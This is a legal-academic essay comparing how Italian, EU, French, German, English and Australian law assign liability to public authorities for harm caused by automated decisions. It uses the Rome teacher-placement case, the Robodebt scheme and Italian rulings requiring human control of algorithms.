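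The defence is still about care, because it depends on the measures the defendant took, and Del Vecchio and Bignoli note that courts judge those measures as things stood before the harm. Cibella calls the defence very hard to establish and concludes that the authority is in effect liable regardless of fault. But Cibella also reports a suggestion to release users from liability if they followed the safety measures that the technical knowledge of the time required. Under that rule, an authority that tested and monitored its model as well as anyone knew how would pay nothing. Article 2050 would therefore help claimants who lack evidence of carelessness, but not those harmed by a careful authority.

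Article 2051 is stricter. It makes a person liable for damage caused by a thing in their custody unless they prove a fortuitous event. The claimant only has to prove that the thing caused the damage. In 2022 the joint chambers of the Court of Cassation confirmed that the custodian's diligence is irrelevant. A fortuitous event must be an unforeseeable and unavoidable natural occurrence, or an equally unforeseeable and unavoidable act of the injured person or a third party.

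Del Vecchio and Bignoli would apply Article 2051 to an authority whose self-learning system malfunctions. They think this would encourage regular checks and maintenance. The authority might escape liability for a cyberattack that nobody could have foreseen or stopped, but not for a hidden flaw in the model, because the flaw is part of the system itself.

Courts have mostly applied the article to physical objects such as roads and lifts, so it is debatable whether a program counts as a "thing". Even this strict rule depends on a form of control, because custody means having effective power over the thing. The authority must be in charge of the system, though it does not need to control each output. If it only rents access to a program on a supplier's servers, it may not be in charge.

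Harmful decisions can also occur without a malfunction. Del Vecchio and Bignoli identify a separate category of cases in which the data are correct and the system works properly, but the result is unreasonable. For these cases, they rely mainly on the authority's duty to give reasons and the affected person's right to comment on the proposed decision. Those safeguards may prevent a bad decision, but they do not determine who should pay if one is made anyway.

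### An asphalt contract in Graz

Under EU procurement law, which governs how authorities buy goods and services, an authority can owe damages without being at fault. The reasons are in case C-314/09, the 2010 judgment that Cavallo Perin cites. The Austrian city of Graz had awarded a contract to supply asphalt after a regional review body rejected complaints from competing bidders. The award later proved unlawful, and the competitors claimed damages. The city had a respectable excuse, since it had acted on an official ruling in its favour.

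Austrian law required fault but presumed it, so the city had to show that it was not to blame. The Court of Justice held that a state may not make damages for a breach of the procurement rules depend on fault, even if the authority has to disprove it. The court reasoned that damages must be an effective alternative to annulment. If authorities could plead lack of fault, some bidders would receive nothing and others would have to wait while the parties argued about blame.

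The ruling applies only to public procurement, so it does not help a teacher or a benefit claimant, and the bidder must still prove the breach, the loss and the causal link. But its reasoning would also fit the case of a teacher whose claim outlasts the school year. If the court had ruled sooner, she could have had the post without proving that anyone was careless. Under a fault rule, she may get neither the post nor compensation because the case took too long. For plainly unlawful decisions, this is perhaps a better argument for strict liability than any general appeal to the risks of technology.

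It also exposes an odd difference in treatment. If a ministry used one faulty scoring program to hire teachers and another to choose a cleaning company, a wrongly rejected company could claim damages under EU procurement law without any inquiry into fault, while a wrongly rejected teacher's claim might depend on one.

### The Rome teacher under these rules

The Tribunale di Roma reasoned much as a court would under strict liability. After finding that the claimant was entitled to the post, the judge went straight to her losses: about €18,155 in salary, €1,513 towards the extra month's pay that Italian employees receive each year, and €1,457 in severance pay.

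She would very probably have won under the Spanish rules. Her loss was real, measurable and specific to her, and she had no duty to bear it because the ranking gave her the job. Bureaucracy delayed the recruitment competition, and that is not force majeure. The defence based on technical knowledge would have failed too, because anyone who read the ministry's order closely could have predicted what the program would do.

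She might have fared worse under Swiss law, even though it does not require fault. The comparison is hypothetical because the cantons run Swiss schools and have their own liability laws. Under the federal act, she would have had to show that the ministry breached an essential duty. The ministry could have replied that it made an ordinary mistake about an unclear rule, which several Italian courts had read the same way.

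Her main difficulty under Article 2050 would have been persuading the judge that assigning supply teachers is a dangerous activity. If she had succeeded, the ministry would have lost, because it offered no evidence of any measure to prevent the error. Article 2051 fits better in one respect, since the ministry wrote and ran the program itself and no outside event interfered. But the program seems to have followed the ministry's order, so the harm came less from a defective thing than from a bad instruction.

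Suppose again that the ministry had used a learned model to score teachers for suitability. Dropping the fault requirement helps the claimant much less here, because she must still prove that the decision was unlawful and that she would otherwise have got the job. In the real case she could do this by comparing her points with her rival's, but with a suitability score there may be nothing to compare. The absence of reasons may make the decision unlawful, but if nobody can tell whether there were good grounds for scoring the other teacher higher, the claimant has not shown that the post should have been hers.

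Courts could instead compensate her for a lost chance. In June 2024 the Court of Justice held in another procurement case, C-547/22, that national law may not rule out such compensation for an unlawfully excluded bidder. If three teachers had equally good claims to a post, each might receive a third of the salary. A judge could make that award without understanding the model, but would need some idea of who else had a realistic claim. Without such awards, an authority could be strictly liable and still pay nothing, most often when its software is hardest to understand.

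### Bad luck and public burdens

Critics of strict liability can accept that claimants face these difficulties but still ask why the public should pay when nobody did anything wrong. When people lose work through illness or recession, the state normally offers limited support, often according to need, rather than their full salary. A teacher misplaced by a carefully tested program may seem unlucky in the same way. Strict liability would give her nine months' pay, while a colleague who fell ill might receive much less. Some of the taxpayers who fund her award will also be poorer than she is.

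One reply comes from the principle in French administrative law that citizens should share public burdens equally. The Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 applied this principle to taxes, and the courts extended it to losses that the state imposes on individuals for the common good. In the *Couitéas* case of 1923, a landowner in Tunisia, then a French protectorate, had won a judgment that allowed him to evict the people living on his land. The government refused to send troops because it feared unrest. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, found the refusal lawful but held that the landowner could claim compensation. The public had gained from keeping the peace, and he could not be expected to bear the whole loss.

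The same reasoning separates the misplaced teacher from the sick one. The ministry exercised a power over the misplaced teacher that she could not refuse, using a method it had chosen because it was quick and cheap, whereas nobody makes a person ill to save public money. The method will produce some errors, and the losses they cause are part of the cost of running it. There is no reason why the people affected should bear those losses alone. If the public must compensate someone for a sacrifice lawfully imposed on them, it is difficult to see why it should refuse when the decision was unlawful.

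French claimants seldom need the principle when a decision is unlawful, because since 1973 the Conseil d'État has treated every unlawful decision as a fault in itself. The principle matters more when an authority has broken no rule, but the loss must then be special, meaning that it falls on a few people, and abnormal, meaning that it is more serious than the ordinary inconveniences of living in a society. A teacher who loses a year's work could probably meet both conditions. But if software lawfully applied a crude rule that cost 200,000 people €15 each, none of them could meet either condition, although their losses would total €3 million.

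## The view that liability follows the choices made before the decision

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time when a child steps into the road. People still hold him responsible because he drank when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing". A person can be responsible for an act they had no control over if they lost control through an earlier choice and could have foreseen where that choice might lead. Aristotle used similar reasoning to explain laws that doubled the penalty for drunken offenders, who could have stayed sober.

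On this view, a public authority can be liable for its earlier choices even if no official could have checked a learned model's placements overnight. Months earlier, people in the ministry chose the system, approved its specification, selected its data and decided how much testing was enough. Once it was running, they decided how often to check the results and whether to keep using it. Cavallaro and Smorto want responsibility to begin when the algorithm is being built.

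The comparison with the driver who drank fits an authority better than an official. The driver made the earlier choice to drink himself, and the ministry, which still exists, likewise made all the choices that led to the error. The official whose name is on the decision may have made none of them, because she may have joined the ministry long after the colleagues who bought the system retired.

Tracing does not lead to strict liability, though. If everyone chose carefully, there is no earlier fault to find, and the authority owes nothing.

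### Data, malfunctions and unreasonable results

Del Vecchio and Bignoli identify three sources of liability for automated decisions: the choice of data, a malfunction, and an unreasonable result from correct data and working software.

Fault is easiest to find in the choice of data. A model trained on appointments in a few northern provinces may misjudge teachers in the south. A competent buyer would have asked where the cases came from. The duty also continues after launch. Del Vecchio and Bignoli want authorities to maintain their systems by checking that the data are still good, revising variables and rules, and correcting the stock of cases.

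An authority that keeps an automated system after a warning, because the system is cheap and already in place, is still making a choice. Australia uses a statistical tool to predict which jobseekers will stay unemployed. In *The Automated Welfare State*, Carney (2023) argues that the tool was cheap and already in place, which partly explains why its fundamentals changed so little for nearly two decades after critics first pointed out the risks.

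A malfunction occurs when software does something its makers did not intend. Leaving aside the strict rule on things in custody, the authority is at fault if reasonable testing or maintenance would have caught the problem. Del Vecchio and Bignoli add that harmful behaviour by a self-learning system may count as a defect if the designers left out internal limits that would have prevented it. People can forbid a result without predicting how the system might reach it. In the Rome case, a simple check could have blocked any assignment that passed over a teacher with more points who had asked for the same post.

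Unreasonable results are the hard case, because software can do what its makers built it to do and still produce them. The makers may have built it to do the wrong thing, or the authority may be using it for a purpose it was not built for. Carney gives the example of models that rate members of a racial minority as more likely to stay unemployed. That rating helps people if it gives them access to voluntary training, but harms them if it leads to compulsory work programmes. The same model, with the same data and accuracy, can therefore be reasonable in one use and unreasonable in another, and the authority decides on the use.

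An authority may also be at fault for how it tested a system. Carney reports that a Flemish tool was 2.6 times more likely to wrongly class jobseekers as at high risk of long-term unemployment if they had been born abroad. Comparing error rates between groups would reveal this pattern, so an authority that tested only for overall accuracy can hardly argue that it had no way to find it.

Del Vecchio and Bignoli rely here on the right to comment on a proposed decision, which gives the authority a chance to correct an absurd result. If the authority drops this step to save time and the result goes through, it is at fault for dropping the step.

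If the ministry took all these steps and a teacher still lost a post for no reason anyone can reconstruct, tracing provides no basis for blaming the ministry.

### How Italian courts look for organisational fault

Under the Italian presumption of fault, the claimant does not have to show which earlier choice went wrong. The authority can plead excusable error, or that nobody could have expected it to act lawfully in the circumstances. Cavallo Perin takes the second defence from a 2012 judgment of the Council of State.

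The inquiry still matters despite the presumption. In 2013 the Council of State told judges to examine whether the administration as an organisation had been negligent or incompetent, while a 2016 judgment focused on excuses such as complex facts. Cavallaro and Smorto, who quote both, think the case law shifts between the two approaches.

For software, the evidence would be the specification, test reports, minutes of the decision to buy, and complaint records. A ministry that kept no test reports will struggle to show that it tested the software.

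But the strength of the presumption varies with the kind of decision. When a program calculates a benefit from fixed rules, the law is usually clear and officials have no discretion, so an unlawful result strongly suggests fault. When a model scores teachers for suitability, the facts are complex and the authority has wide discretion, so an unlawful result is weaker evidence of fault. The presumption would then help claimants least against the systems they understand least. Courts could avoid this by examining the decision to use the model, because it is much easier to find out whether anyone tested the model before buying it than to judge a teacher's suitability.

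### Whether opacity can be an excuse

An authority might argue that a model nobody can explain counts as a complex matter under the 2016 judgment. The obvious reply is that the authority chose to use the model, and the same reply applies when any other tool fails.

Del Vecchio and Bignoli argue, more technically, that if an algorithm is incomprehensible, so is the inquiry that led to the decision, which breaches the principles of fair procedure. On this reasoning, opacity makes the decision unlawful, so an authority that offered it as an excuse would be helping to prove the breach.

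A supplier's secrecy does little to excuse the authority. The Council of State held in 2020 that firms that supply software for the exercise of public power accept the transparency that comes with it. An authority that signed a contract without a right to inspect the program could have insisted on that right.

The other defence, that the authority could not have been expected to act lawfully, is usually weak because an alternative existed. Before the ministry bought a learned model it had a simpler program, and before that it had clerks. The defence would be stronger if a statute obliged a local council to use a national system that it could not inspect. It would also have some force in an emergency, such as a pandemic that brought in a million claims in a month. If processing them by hand would have left people without money until the autumn, an opaque tool might have been the least bad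 choice. Even then, the defence would excuse only the choice of tool. The authority would still have to explain why it did not monitor the results or correct them quickly.

### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It was an automated system that used income averaging to recover overpaid social security benefits.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office held figures for longer periods, often a whole year, so the system divided the total evenly between the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The system would spread her A$26,000 over the whole year and count A$1,000 as her income for each fortnight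 on benefits. She would then be asked to explain the difference. If she could not, or did not reply, the system would record a debt.

The government deducted these debts from later benefits, took them from tax refunds and bank accounts, and used private collection agencies. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

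In Del Vecchio and Bignoli's terms, this was an unreasonable result from correct data and working software. Even if the tax office's totals were accurate and the division correct, the debt would be false for anyone with irregular earnings. Justice Murphy, who wrote the 2021 judgment, said it should have been obvious to ministers and senior public servants that many people on benefits do not earn a steady income.

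Some of them had received warnings. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reproduces findings by a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document noting that the plan would need a change in the law. Within weeks, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed. Cabinet approved it as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Commission found that Morrison had failed to ask why the advice had changed and had thereby allowed Cabinet to be misled. He rejected the findings against him.

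The Commission also found that by early 2017 it was clear the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and that the government should have abandoned it or changed it drastically. It continued for almost three more years. A tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but each ruling settled only one person's case and did not correct the scheme's design. Carney estimates that tribunal reviews corrected 0.05% of robodebts.

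The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme published its *Report* in July 2023. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted its description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The *Report* contains 57 recommendations, and in a sealed chapter the Commission recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution.

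### Two settlements

People who had received the demands began a class action in November 2019. They claimed negligence and unjust enrichment, which requires a defendant to return money it had no right to take, whether or not it was careless. The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging.

The parties reached a first settlement in November 2020, and Murphy approved it the following June. The government had by then refunded A$707.9 million and promised to return the rest, according to the law firm Maurice Blackburn. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the additional A$112 million as interest, including legal costs. In effect, people got their money back and some compensation for the delay, but little for their distress.

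Murphy thought the applicants could prove that ministers and senior public servants should have known averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the applicants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action sought to appeal against the settlement and add a claim for misfeasance in public office. That claim requires an official to have known that an act was unlawful and likely to harm people, or to have been recklessly indifferent to both.

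The government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025, and Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides up to A$548.5 million: A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. People who paid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750, while most others must prove some loss to receive A$1,000. They can instead ask for an individual assessment, capped at A$20,000 for distress and similar harm and A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers close relatives who became mentally ill after a death to which a robodebt contributed.

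The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost of more than A$2.4 billion. That total seems to include debts the government cancelled before anyone paid them. The refunds and the two settlements come to about A$1.4 billion. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028.

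Both claims were settled, so no court decided whether the government had been negligent or its officials had committed misfeasance. But Beach said that if the applicants had proved misfeasance by the officials, they would have had no trouble making the government liable for it.

Robodebt supports tracing liability to earlier choices. The fault lay in the choice of method in 2015 and the decision to continue in 2017, and nobody needed to examine an individual debt notice to find it. But the calculation was simple enough to do by hand and the government could have stopped it at any time, so the case is poor evidence about software that nobody understands.

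The view also has a practical weakness, because claimants can trace harm to an earlier choice only if they know who made it and what that person knew at the time. In Robodebt, finding this out took a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported that the government gave it more than 958,000 documents. A single teacher who has lost a job will not get such an inquiry. The Italian rule that the authority must disprove fault could help her more than any theory of responsibility.

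### A duty of care in design

Unjust enrichment helped people from whom the government had taken money. It would not help someone who was wrongly refused a benefit by software, because the authority has nothing of hers to return. In *Challenging a 'Hurt First, Fix Later' Algorithmic System*, Qian (2025) therefore wants English and Australian courts to apply negligence law to the design of welfare software as well as its use.

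A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. Claimants suing public authorities often fail to establish the duty. Qian bases the argument for a duty on two English cases from the 1970s.

In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), three officers in charge of young offenders on an island went to bed and left them unsupervised. Some of the boys escaped and damaged a yacht. The Home Office argued that it gave the boys more freedom as a matter of policy, to train them to be responsible. The House of Lords accepted that the open regime was a policy choice but held that supervising the boys was an operational task, which the officers had to perform with care. Qian applies the same distinction to welfare software. Deciding to use software against fraud is a policy choice, but processing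 people's information and acting on the results are operational tasks.

Qian uses *Dutton v Bognor Regis* (1972) to extend the argument to design. A council inspector had approved the foundations of a house built on an old rubbish tip, and the house later cracked. Lord Denning held that the council's extensive control over building work carried a duty to exercise that control properly. Qian reasons that an authority has at least as much control over its own software. It approves the design, the design determines how the system treats everyone, and the people affected can do very little about it.

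Qian cites the government's development of Robodebt as an example of poor design. The government used the waterfall method, finishing each stage before starting the next, with little room to go back. That method may be adequate for sending everyone the same payment, but it is poorly suited to an investigation, where new information about a person should be able to change the outcome.

The line between policy and operations is harder to draw for software than for officers who fall asleep on duty. The Robodebt applicants avoided the problem by challenging only how the government operated the scheme. Yet averaging was part of the plan the minister approved, so the most harmful design choice could be treated as policy. The best answer is probably that no policy discretion allows a government to calculate debts in a way the statute does not permit.

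That answer is not available when the design is lawful. Suppose a department can set a fraud model to flag 10,000 people and catch 2,000 frauds, or to flag 50,000 and catch 4,000. An engineer enters the setting, but choosing it also means deciding how many innocent people the department is willing to suspect to save money. Judges would be reluctant to choose the number themselves, but they could ask whether the department knew the error rates when it chose, and whether it let people respond before it stopped their payments. The issue is current in Britain, where Qian reports that campaigners found the Department for Work and Pensions had wrongly flagged more than 200,000 people for possible fraud or error. The information regulator found no evidence that the department's algorithms had caused undue harm.

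Qian acknowledges that the case law has moved the other way. Since the late 1980s, English courts have been wary of imposing new duties on public authorities, partly because they feared a flood of claims, and Australian courts have arguably been warier. Murphy doubted that the Robodebt applicants could establish a duty of care and called their claim novel and untested. According to Level 27 Chambers, he described the negligence claims as "something of a distraction".

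The type of loss is a bigger problem, which Qian mentions but perhaps underrates. The House of Lords overruled *Dutton* in 1990 because the house owner had suffered only financial loss, without injury or damage to other property. Most victims of a wrong benefit decision also suffer only financial loss, and English law seldom compensates such loss when it is caused by carelessness. Australian law is more open to these claims. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), potato growers recovered for lost sales after a company had introduced a crop disease to a neighbouring farm. Chief Justice Gleeson gave weight to the defendant's knowledge of an identifiable group of people who were reliant and therefore vulnerable, a description that fits benefit recipients well.

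In 2022 an Australian appeal court rejected the claim that the environment minister owed children a duty of care over climate change, partly because the minister had so little control over the harm. A welfare department could not easily argue that it had so little control over harm caused by a system it commissions, runs and can switch off.

### When nobody could have foreseen the harm

The main objection to tracing is that the people who made the earlier choice may not have been able to foresee the harm. The philosopher Manuel Vargas made this objection in a 2005 article, "The Trouble with Tracing". In one of his examples, a teenager deliberately becomes obnoxious to make himself popular. Decades later, as a manager, he dismisses employees with casual cruelty because that is now his character. People blame him for it, but at 15 he could not have foreseen that he would one day dismiss anyone.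 John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that the teenager could have foreseen that he would treat people badly, and that this was enough to hold him responsible.

The same reply works for software up to a point, since a ministry can expect some errors without knowing whom they will affect. But it is difficult to decide how general the foresight may be. If it were enough to know that software sometimes goes wrong, every authority that used a computer would have foreseen every error, and a rule about careful choices would in effect impose strict liability.

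In negligence law, foreseeing a risk does not by itself make it careless to take it. A court also considers how likely and how serious the harm is, and what it would cost to prevent. An authority may reasonably use a model that errs in 2% of cases if it tells people what it has decided and corrects mistakes within days. The same error rate would be unacceptable if the mistakes left people without money for months.

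Authorities can make this assessment before they start. Australia's disability insurance agency piloted a chatbot called Nadia, which was meant to learn from conversations with clients and take over part of their case management. Nobody could have listed its future mistakes, but the agency abandoned the roll-out because, as Carney reports, a single wrong decision might have disrupted someone's ability to live a normal life.

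Another problem with the objection is that the authority makes the choice more than once. An authority that runs a system for years repeatedly decides to continue, each time with more complaints, appeals and results to go on, so the system's errors become harder to call unforeseeable. Even if nobody in the Australian government could have foreseen the harm in 2015, a defence of unforeseeability would have been hopeless by 2017.

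This does not help the people whom an error affects first. Suppose the ministry tests its model well, but in September the model misplaces 40 teachers because of a flaw that no reasonable test would have revealed. The ministry learns of the flaw in October but fails to correct it, and in December the model misplaces 40 more. The December teachers can recover their pay because the ministry chose to keep using the model, but if liability depends on earlier fault, the September teachers get nothing, even though they lost the same jobs through the same flaw.

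## The view that software must stay under human control to be used at all

The teachers misplaced in September could argue instead that the ministry should never have used the model, because nobody there could check its placements or overrule them. On this view, an authority may use software only if people can control it. Without that control, every decision made by the software is unlawful, and the authority cannot use its lack of control as an excuse, because its wrong was to use software it could not control.

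On this view, the ministry is liable if it had no control over the model's results, even if it chose the model carefully and tested it as well as anyone could. It should have used a simpler program, or clerks. If liability depended on earlier fault, careful choice would be a complete defence.

This rule governs only the use of software. A court that accepts it will annul the decision, but a claimant who wants money must still meet the usual conditions for damages.

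### Power that an authority may not hand on

If a statute lets a minister choose teachers, the minister cannot let a recruitment firm choose them. Lawyers call this the principle of non-delegation. It limits how far public bodies may pass on decisions that affect people's rights, so that somebody answers for each decision and people can contest it. In *Decision-making power and responsibility in an automated administration*, Langer (2024) applies the principle to software. She argues that an authority that automates its decisions delegates them both to the company that develops the program and to the algorithm.

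When a ministry uses a model to score teachers for suitability, the developers decide which facts about a teacher count, although the statute left that decision to the ministry. Training then gives those facts weights that neither the ministry nor the developers chose. An official who signs the list afterwards has neither selected the facts nor weighed them. If the ministry had no permission to hand over the choice, it broke the law when it began using the model, even if every placement turned out well. Langer does not want authorities to give up software, and ends with suggestions for using it within the rule of law.

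Courts have relaxed the principle before. In *Carltona* (1943), the owners of an English food factory complained that an official had requisitioned it, although Parliament had given the power to ministers. The Court of Appeal replied that ministers have too much to do to decide everything themselves, so an official's decision counts as the minister's, and the minister answers for it to Parliament. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* (Butler, 2025) argues that the British doctrine now permits a great deal of delegation within government but has serious difficulty accommodating algorithms. One difficulty is that a minister can ask an official why she requisitioned a factory, and move her to other work if the answer is poor, but cannot do the same with an algorithm.

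Insisting that only a human can decide may also harm the citizen. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Australian tax office sent a man a computer-generated letter that named a lump sum and appeared to waive the interest on his debt. After he paid the sum, the office demanded the interest. A majority of the Federal Court's appeal judges sided with the office, holding that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest.

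The *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022), published by the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers, would prevent that result. They attribute the decision to whoever operates the system, and the operator may not deny that the decision is its own. The Institute also proposes that automation alone should not normally make a decision invalid. Under the principles, then, a decision can be the authority's own even if no human took it, which is hard to reconcile with a strict rule against delegation.

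*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that some decisions can never legitimately go to an algorithm, however capable the technology becomes. These are decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercion, have irreversible consequences or need moral judgement in context. The paper argues that a human must take part in making each of these decisions and be accountable for it. A refusal of disability benefit could fall into at least two of these categories.

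A rule that ignores how well the software performs can cause more errors. Suppose clerks assign 3% of 100,000 teachers to the wrong job, and a model whose decisions nobody can explain does so for 1%. Banning the model puts 2,000 more people in the wrong job. Defenders of the ban can reply that the 1,000 teachers the model misplaces cannot find out why and have little chance of proving an error. This is a serious objection to the model, but it does not obviously justify misplacing 2,000 more teachers. The Italian courts had to decide how much of the strict rule to keep.

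### The Italian teacher cases

The first judges to consider the matter required officials to keep nearly all control. Tomassi (2026), in *Garanzie e limiti all'uso dei sistemi d'intelligenza artificiale nel procedimento amministrativo*, describes a series of rulings by the regional administrative court in Rome, which hears challenges to government ministries. In 2018 the court held that even a perfect program could never fully replace a human official's inquiry and judgement. Officials could use software as a tool as long as they remained in charge of the inquiry. Otherwise, nobody would be answerable for the procedure, and the people affected would have nobody to address.

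The Council of State was far more welcoming. Its April 2019 ruling, 2270/2019, concerned teachers whom the ministry had hired under the 2015 school reform. As Tomassi recounts, the algorithm assigned them subjects and types of school they had never worked in. They had asked for upper secondary schools but received lower secondary ones, and all of them had to move to distant provinces. In the next phase of hiring, lower-ranked colleagues got the subject they wanted in their home province. The supply-teacher program went wrong in much the same way years later.

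The Council encouraged public bodies to automate repetitive work that involves no discretion, but attached conditions. The authority must make any discretionary choice when it designs the software, and must keep testing and updating it. People must be able to know the rule the software applies, even though it is written in technical language, and judges must be able to review every part of the process. The teachers won because nobody could tell them how the algorithm had distributed the posts. The Council treated that as a defect in itself, so the teachers did not have to find the mistake.

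Ruling 8472/2019 followed in December and concerned the mass transfers of teachers under the same reform. The lower court had found for the teachers because, in its view, an algorithm could not run the procedure. The Council upheld the result for different reasons. Nobody could understand how the algorithm had worked, and it had sent experienced teachers hundreds of kilometres away while colleagues with weaker claims got the places they wanted. The Council also stopped limiting the use of algorithms to decisions without discretion, and drew three principles from EU law: people must be able to know about and understand the automated process, the decision must not rest on the algorithm alone, and the algorithm must not discriminate.

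The second principle is non-exclusivity, which requires the process to include a human contribution able to control, validate or refute the automatic decision. The authority must also be able to verify that the results are logical and correct, and there must always be an identifiable body that answers for them. Ruling 881/2020, issued in February, repeats much of the earlier judgment and is the one lawyers usually quote. Benelli's *I sistemi di intelligenza artificiale nella giurisprudenza amministrativa* reproduces long passages from it.

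Refuting a decision requires the most of an official, who can validate a list just by signing it. To refute a placement, she needs a reason to think it wrong, the authority to change it, and enough time to find that reason and make the change. She does not necessarily need to understand the model, because she could take the teacher's file and decide the case afresh. But then the ministry would save no work, and it would be odd to buy a model. The rulings do not settle whether an official must look at every case. In 2023 the Council wrote that an algorithm is acceptable if it allows people to revise its results, which suggests that the possibility of revision may be enough.

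The Council wanted software to stay under human control so that the ordinary rules of liability could apply. It quoted the European Parliament's 2017 warning about robots and the traditional rules of liability, and concluded that the final decision must be traceable to the competent authority. Those who think liability ends with control start from the same worry but would not hold the authority liable, whereas the Council would not let the authority use software it cannot control.

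### The farmer and the new algorithm

A farmer in the mountains of Salerno province received €23,729.84 in public support for 2018 and €19,709.67 for 2019 under a scheme that compensates farms for the extra costs of working at altitude. AGEA, the agency that pays the support, had published the formula, which used the height and slope of the land. It later ran his claims through what it called a new algorithm and told him it had overpaid him, without saying what the new algorithm was.

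Sforna (2023), in *Le garanzie di conoscibilità degli algoritmi*, analyses the resulting judgment, no. 7003/2022 of the regional administrative court in Naples. The judges wrote at length about keeping a "human in the loop", an official who must be able to step in at any moment to talk to the person concerned, check the data and keep the procedure under constant control. They added that complicated calculations strengthen the duty to give reasons, because the authority has to explain them in terms a person without technical training can follow.

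The judges annulled AGEA's notices because it had not heard the farmer or given adequate reasons. It had referred vaguely to the legislation and to European Commission guidance, without naming the rule that let it recalculate past payments. The judges did not have to establish whether an official had looked at the new figures. In all these disputes, including the earlier teacher cases, the judges insisted on human control, but the claimants won because the authority could not explain its decision or had reached illogical results. The courts have not yet had to decide whether to annul a decision that the authority explained clearly but no official reviewed.

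Annulment suited the farmer because the agency wanted money back, and without valid notices it had no demand to enforce, although it could try again with proper reasons. Annulment does much less for a teacher who has lost a year's pay.

Sforna expects judges to decide case by case whether an authority can govern the algorithm it uses, and whether anyone can follow the steps that led to the decision. She also reports a practical worry among Italian scholars that officials need some knowledge of mathematics and computing to control a system, and that authorities often understand their own software no better than the public does.

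### What Italy has written into law

Parliament and government have since written parts of this case law into legislation. Article 30 of the 2023 public contracts code encourages authorities to automate their tenders. When they buy or develop software to do so, they must secure the source code and the documentation needed to understand it, and their contracts must provide for correcting errors. The code repeats the Council of State's formula of a human contribution able to control, validate or refute the decision. A 2024 decree applies the same formula to automated decisions about whether inspected businesses comply with their obligations.

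Article 30 has a large gap. Benelli quotes ruling 4857/2025, in which the Council of State held that these principles govern only decisions taken by an algorithm, not software that merely supports a human decision. This exclusion is sensible for a spreadsheet that adds up scores, but it also gives an authority that wants to avoid the duties on source code and human control a reason to call its system decision support and have somebody sign the result.

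Article 14 of Law 132/2025, Italy's general statute on artificial intelligence, allows authorities to use artificial intelligence only to support their decisions. Its use must respect the autonomy and decision-making power of the person, "che resta l'unica responsabile" (who remains the only one responsible) for the decisions and procedures in which they have used it. People must also be able to know how the system works and trace its use. Italian authorities may therefore use a learned model to help place teachers, but a person must make the placements.

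The natural reading of the words about sole responsibility is that they exclude the machine from responsibility, not the authority, though they could alarm officials. Article 28 of the Constitution extends officials' civil liability to the state, and an ordinary statute cannot repeal it. Article 14 names who must take the decision and does not change the conditions for damages, so it does not make the official pay regardless of fault.

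Law 132/2025 covers artificial intelligence as EU law defines it, which excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The supply-teacher software in Rome is such a program. It may therefore go on deciding by itself, subject to the case law, even though it is the software that has cost the ministry money.

Neither Article 30 nor Article 14 sets a fine for authorities or a special right to damages. A decision that breaches them is unlawful, and the person affected can ask a court to annul it. But under Italy's law on administrative procedure, a court does not annul a decision for a procedural or formal defect if the law left no choice about the outcome and the result plainly could not have been different. An authority that automates a simple calculation without any human involvement therefore faces little legal risk if the result is correct.

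### Germany and Spain

Bremen's constitution of 1947 contains the sentence "Man outranks technology and machines". German federal law puts this idea into practice by giving the legislature control over which procedures may be fully automated. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act requires the legislature to authorise full automation in advance, through specific provisions for procedures that suit a computer and leave no discretion. It does not require an official to check each result. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration as examples.

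Tax and social benefits have their own codes, whose looser wording lets officials leave a case entirely to the software unless something about it calls for a person. In practice, tax officials review returns that a risk-management program flags as unusual, returns that staff pick at random, and returns whose filers ask for an official in a special section of the form. All other taxpayers receive an assessment that no human has read. Bavaria's digital law of 2022 drops the ban on automating discretionary decisions but requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and to give people a contact person.

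Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer also report that scholars consider a fully automated decision without the legal provision required by section 35a unlawful but not void, so it stands until somebody challenges it. In the scholars' view, the authority cannot repair the defect afterwards and must start a new procedure. But they regard the section as procedural, and a court may disregard a procedural breach that clearly did not affect the result. They consider it more serious when software exercises discretion, because the decision is then also wrong in substance and may be void, meaning that it never had legal effect.

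Section 35a gives no right to damages, so a claimant must sue under section 839 of the Civil Code and show fault. A breach of section 35a may help her show it. The driver in Nuremberg lost because nobody at the city had been careless about the lights. But a person refused a licence by software that no statute allowed could argue that the officials who put it into service were at fault, since they should have known the limits of their powers. She would still have to show that they owed this duty to her and that a lawful decision would have granted her the licence.

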